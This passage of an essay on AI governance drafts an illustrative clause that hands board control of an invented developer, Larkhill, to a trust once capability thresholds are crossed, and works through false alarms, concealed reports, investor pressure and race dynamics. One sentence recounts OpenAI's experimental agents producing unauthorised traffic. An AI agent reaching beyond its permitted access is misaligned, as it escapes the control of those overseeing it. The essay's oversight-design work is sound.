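| White House Accord | None | An outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody | Each company, since the accord is voluntary | Penalties and speed |

None of the proposals in the table would change who elects a developer's directors. Most proposals to transfer more than a veto involve a state or a group of states. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, for example, considers a single American project under direct government control. Anthropic's trust gained a board majority, but on a schedule based on dates and fundraising. A trigger that transfers a board majority when AI reaches a given capability therefore has to combine parts of several designs.

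### An illustrative clause

The example clause below is written for an invented AI developer called Larkhill, and every number in it is open to debate. Larkhill has annual revenue of $30 billion and a board of seven, all elected by its stockholders. A purpose trust has held a special share since the company's first funding round.

1. **Thresholds.** A review starts if Larkhill uses more than 10^28 operations for training in any twelve months, if its annual revenue passes $50 billion, or if the evaluators estimate that AI has raised the pace of its AI progress by half. Larkhill must report a crossing within five days.
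2. **Presumption.** The trust's rights grow on the dates in item 4 unless the evaluators first find, with at least 90 percent confidence, that AI has not doubled the pace of Larkhill's progress.
3. **Verifier.** A university institute picks three evaluators by lot from a list of qualified people. They work inside Larkhill all year, and a fund into which Larkhill has already paid five years of costs pays them.
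4. **Stages.** On the day of the crossing, the trust gains access to everything Larkhill's directors can see. On day 60 it gains a veto over larger training runs, new releases and agents outside a sandbox. On day 240 it gains the right to elect four of the seven directors.
5. **Holder.** The trust has an endowment of $300 million and 40 technical staff of its own.
6. **Amendment.** Any change requires the consent of the trust and of an outside foundation, which holds one share with no other rights.
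7. **Standing.** The trust's enforcer may sue over a breach. If the enforcer does nothing for 14 days, the foundation may sue. The trust keeps any rights it has already gained while the case continues.

Each threshold in the first item is weak alone. Compute limits become less useful as algorithms improve, a revenue threshold misses a model that Larkhill uses only in-house, and the pace of research is hard to estimate. If each threshold caught 70 percent of real crossings and gave a false alarm in 10 percent of years, and their errors were independent, at least one would catch 97 percent of crossings, and at least one would give a false alarm in 27 percent of years. The real gain would be smaller, because a company that hid a powerful model could both stay under the revenue threshold and mislead the evaluators. All three thresholds apply to the company, so Larkhill gains nothing by splitting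 one large training run into several. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly proposed tying regulation to the firm instead of to each model.

The presumption determines which side benefits when the evidence is uncertain. An evaluator with METR's November range for Anthropic, roughly 1.3 to 3 times, could not rule out a doubling, so the veto would pass to the trust under Larkhill's clause. Developers have already accepted a mild form of this rule. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several of them added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. However, they kept control of their models, so they gave up much less by being cautious than Larkhill would. The presumption also gives Larkhill a reason to share its evidence quickly, since it loses the veto if it misses the deadline.

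Larkhill's evaluators have no other part in the transfer, to avoid the conflict of interest that FINMA had over Credit Suisse. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that evaluators inside a company can work as bank supervisors do, because serious government penalties back the supervisors. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervision began by agreement. For example, long before the Federal Reserve existed, New York's banks policed one another through a clearing house, which could suspend or expel a member that failed an inspection. But Larkhill does not need its evaluators the way a bank needed the clearing house, so the clause gives the evaluators' silence a consequence that a court can enforce.

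The trust needs its own staff and money because trustees who rely on the company for information will struggle to challenge it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and another executive usually have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). The company needs both the board and the trust to approve its risk report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other AI systems already pose.

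Sharma also describes who can enforce Anthropic's trust agreement, which the company published with its stock market filing. Outside shareholders can sue only if they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant votes continuously for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. Somebody who first bought shares at the November 2026 listing therefore cannot qualify before November 2027. The trustees, the company and the founders' voting company can also sue, but all three might have agreed to the change being challenged. Larkhill's foundation, by contrast, has no stake in the company's profits and guards similar clauses elsewhere, like the foundation that holds Ecosia's veto.

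### A false alarm

In March, Larkhill trains a family of weather models and crosses the compute threshold, though AI has sped up its progress by only a fifth.

1. On the day of the crossing, the trust's staff gain access to Larkhill's records. Larkhill could stop this only by breaking the agreement and facing a lawsuit. Complying costs it some staff time and a slightly higher risk of leaks.
2. For the next 60 days Larkhill trains and sells as before. The evaluators can end the process at any point, and on day 40 they do. Their review costs the fund $3 million.
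3. If they ran late, the trust would gain its veto on day 60. The trustees could choose not to use it. If they did block a release worth $10 million a day until the evaluators finished on day 90, Larkhill would lose $300 million.
4. The board majority would still be 150 days away, so even a very late review would probably finish before the trust could elect a director.

If false alarms occur in 27 percent of years and one review in ten goes as badly as the late review, the expected cost is about $9 million a year. That is small for a company with $30 billion in revenue. The cost would be much larger if the board majority were transferred on the first day, because new directors could cancel projects that would be hard to restart.

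### A developer that delays its report

Larkhill's own researchers conclude on 1 April that AI has doubled the pace of their work. Its managers withhold the analysis from the evaluators, who find it on 1 October. The managers have delayed the transfer of control by six months without facing any penalty.

The clause counts its days from the crossing, so the trust gains its veto at once and its board majority about eight weeks later. But this only puts Larkhill where it would have been if it had reported on time, and the managers have had six more months of control, so the clause also needs a penalty. If successful concealment is worth $2 billion to the managers and they have a 20 percent chance of being caught before they benefit, the penalty has to exceed $8 billion to deter them. If the chance is 50 percent, it only has to exceed $2 billion. Putting evaluators inside the company makes detection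 more likely, and so can deter concealment as much as a very large increase in the penalty.

A fine would also fall on stockholders who may have known nothing. A better penalty would give the trust its board majority on the day it discovers the concealment, because the managers would lose the control they were trying to keep. They could then stop the transfer only by persuading a judge that the delay was honest, which it sometimes will be. In May 2026, engineers at OpenAI noticed unauthorised traffic from its experimental agents but did not understand how much it mattered until an audit in July, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. A drafter could avoid arguments over intent by applying the penalty to any report more than 90 days late, whatever the reason. This would leave a dishonest company much less to litigate, although it would sometimes punish an honest one.

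### A crossing during a fundraising round

Larkhill's revenue passes $50 billion while it is raising $40 billion from investors. The lead investor says it will invest only if Larkhill deletes the trust's right to a board majority.

| Who might stop the transfer | How | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluators | Find that AI has not doubled the pace of progress | The price of a fast review |
| The board and stockholders | Vote to delete the right | The vote has no effect unless the trust and the foundation consent |
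| The trust and the foundation | Consent to the deletion | Their reputations, and perhaps a lawsuit from the enforcer |
| The lead investor | Refuse to pay until the others give in | Its place in the round; Larkhill may lose $40 billion |
| Employees | Threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023 | Shares they have not yet earned |
| Larkhill's managers | License the models to a new company that the investors own | Nothing, as the clause stands |

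SoftBank made a similar demand of OpenAI, which changed its structure. At Larkhill the pressure would shift to the foundation's directors, who would be told that a less careful rival will win if the company runs out of money. They could hold out more easily if Larkhill had cash in reserve. Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, boards work out what a 90-day delay would cost. If Larkhill spends $2 billion a month more than it earns, it would need $6 billion to survive 90 days without new money.

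Investors who know about the clause from the start can pay less. If they value Larkhill at $400 billion without the trigger, and see a 30 percent chance that the trust's majority will cost them $100 billion, they will value it at $370 billion. To raise $40 billion, Larkhill then has to sell 9.8 percent of the company instead of 9.1 percent, a difference most founders could accept. An investor who discovers the clause halfway through the round may withdraw, so the company should explain it in every earlier round.

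The last row of the table shows a gap. Microsoft gained rights to OpenAI's future models through a licence, and Larkhill's managers could use one to strip the company of its value before the trust took control. The clause should therefore bar Larkhill from exclusively licensing its models' weights, selling important assets or issuing new voting shares during a review without the trust's consent. These restrictions would last at most 240 days, so they would be a small burden on an honest company.

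### Choices that remain open

Larkhill's trigger takes effect automatically unless someone finds a reason to stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that such a rule moves discretion to the people who define, measure and verify the threshold, rather than removing it. They want every override published with a name and a reason. A fully discretionary trigger would handle surprises better, but the trustees would have to choose to confront executives they might see every week. I think an automatic default is worth its false alarms, mainly because the first stage imposes so little burden.

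Designers also disagree about how easy the trigger should be to change. Anthropic's June framework calls for a review of its thresholds at least once a year. That makes more sense for a compute limit, which will soon be out of date, than for the identity of the holder. Larkhill could let its evaluators adjust the numbers each year but still require the foundation's consent for any change to the trust's rights. The foundation would then have far fewer requests to consider, and an attempt to weaken the trust could not be passed off as a technical update.

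### The company that binds itself alone

One objection is that a developer with a trigger will lose ground to rivals without one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that rivals can undercut a company that spends more on safety, which pressures companies to weaken their voluntary commitments.

Gan estimates how much one company's restraint achieves. In the model, three developers each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three have at stake, but a developer that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Delaying by a month is worthwhile for a single developer only if it reduces the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total risk of catastrophe, by at least

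*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), *κ* (0.075) measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds, and *π* (one half) is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term is 0.75 percent and the second is 7.5 percent, so a developer needs a reduction of about 8.3 percent. Under a rule that slows all three developers equally, their relative positions don't change and each developer's risk counts in full. A month's delay is then worthwhile for a reduction of only 0.25 percent.

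When all three race, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If one almost stops its capability research, the other two slow down somewhat and the chance falls to 57 percent. A shared rule lowers it to 47 percent if the rule can delay everyone by no more than a year, and to 6 percent if the delay has no limit.

These figures describe a scenario and are not a forecast. Gan took the 75 percent from another group's scenario and set the strength of the competition so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on research. If the starting risk is 25 percent, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, so coordination still helps a great deal. In the main scenario, one developer's restraint still lowers the risk by 18 percentage points.

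The objection applies less directly to a control trigger than to a promise to slow down, because the trigger only changes who decides whether to slow down. Larkhill's trustees would still face the same race, though, and might let the company keep up with its rivals if they concluded that slowing down would only let a less careful company take the lead.

One reply is to bind everyone by law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) unilaterally committed Anthropic to giving evaluators employee-like access, but argued that limits on the pace of progress need coordination across the industry and some help from governments. American antitrust law is one reason government help matters. Felstead explains that developers who agreed among themselves to pause would risk having the agreement ruled automatically illegal, as courts usually do with agreements to restrict output. A shared auditor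 with objective tests might persuade a court to weigh the benefits instead. If a law required the pause, the companies would not be breaking antitrust law. But a national law would not bind foreign rivals and may take years to pass. Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, according to a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

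Another reply is to make the trigger bind one company only if others are bound too. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have their stops take effect once a set number of developers had signed, as treaties often do. Larkhill could start sharing information with its trust immediately, but delay the veto and the board majority until, say, four of the six largest developers had adopted matching clauses. Larkhill would then risk little by signing first. Antitrust law might be less of an obstacle to this than to an agreed pause, since moving board seats does not restrict output. A court could still object if the new directors all slowed development together.

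Each developer would also have a reason to let the others sign first, and the fourth could demand concessions in return for signing. Gan notes that even after four had signed, a developer could improve its odds by secretly speeding up, so the evaluators would need to compare what they saw at different companies. Larkhill could limit the waiting by having its own veto take effect after three years whether or not anyone else had signed. Investors would then want to know, before they invested, what Larkhill would do if it were still the only one to have signed.
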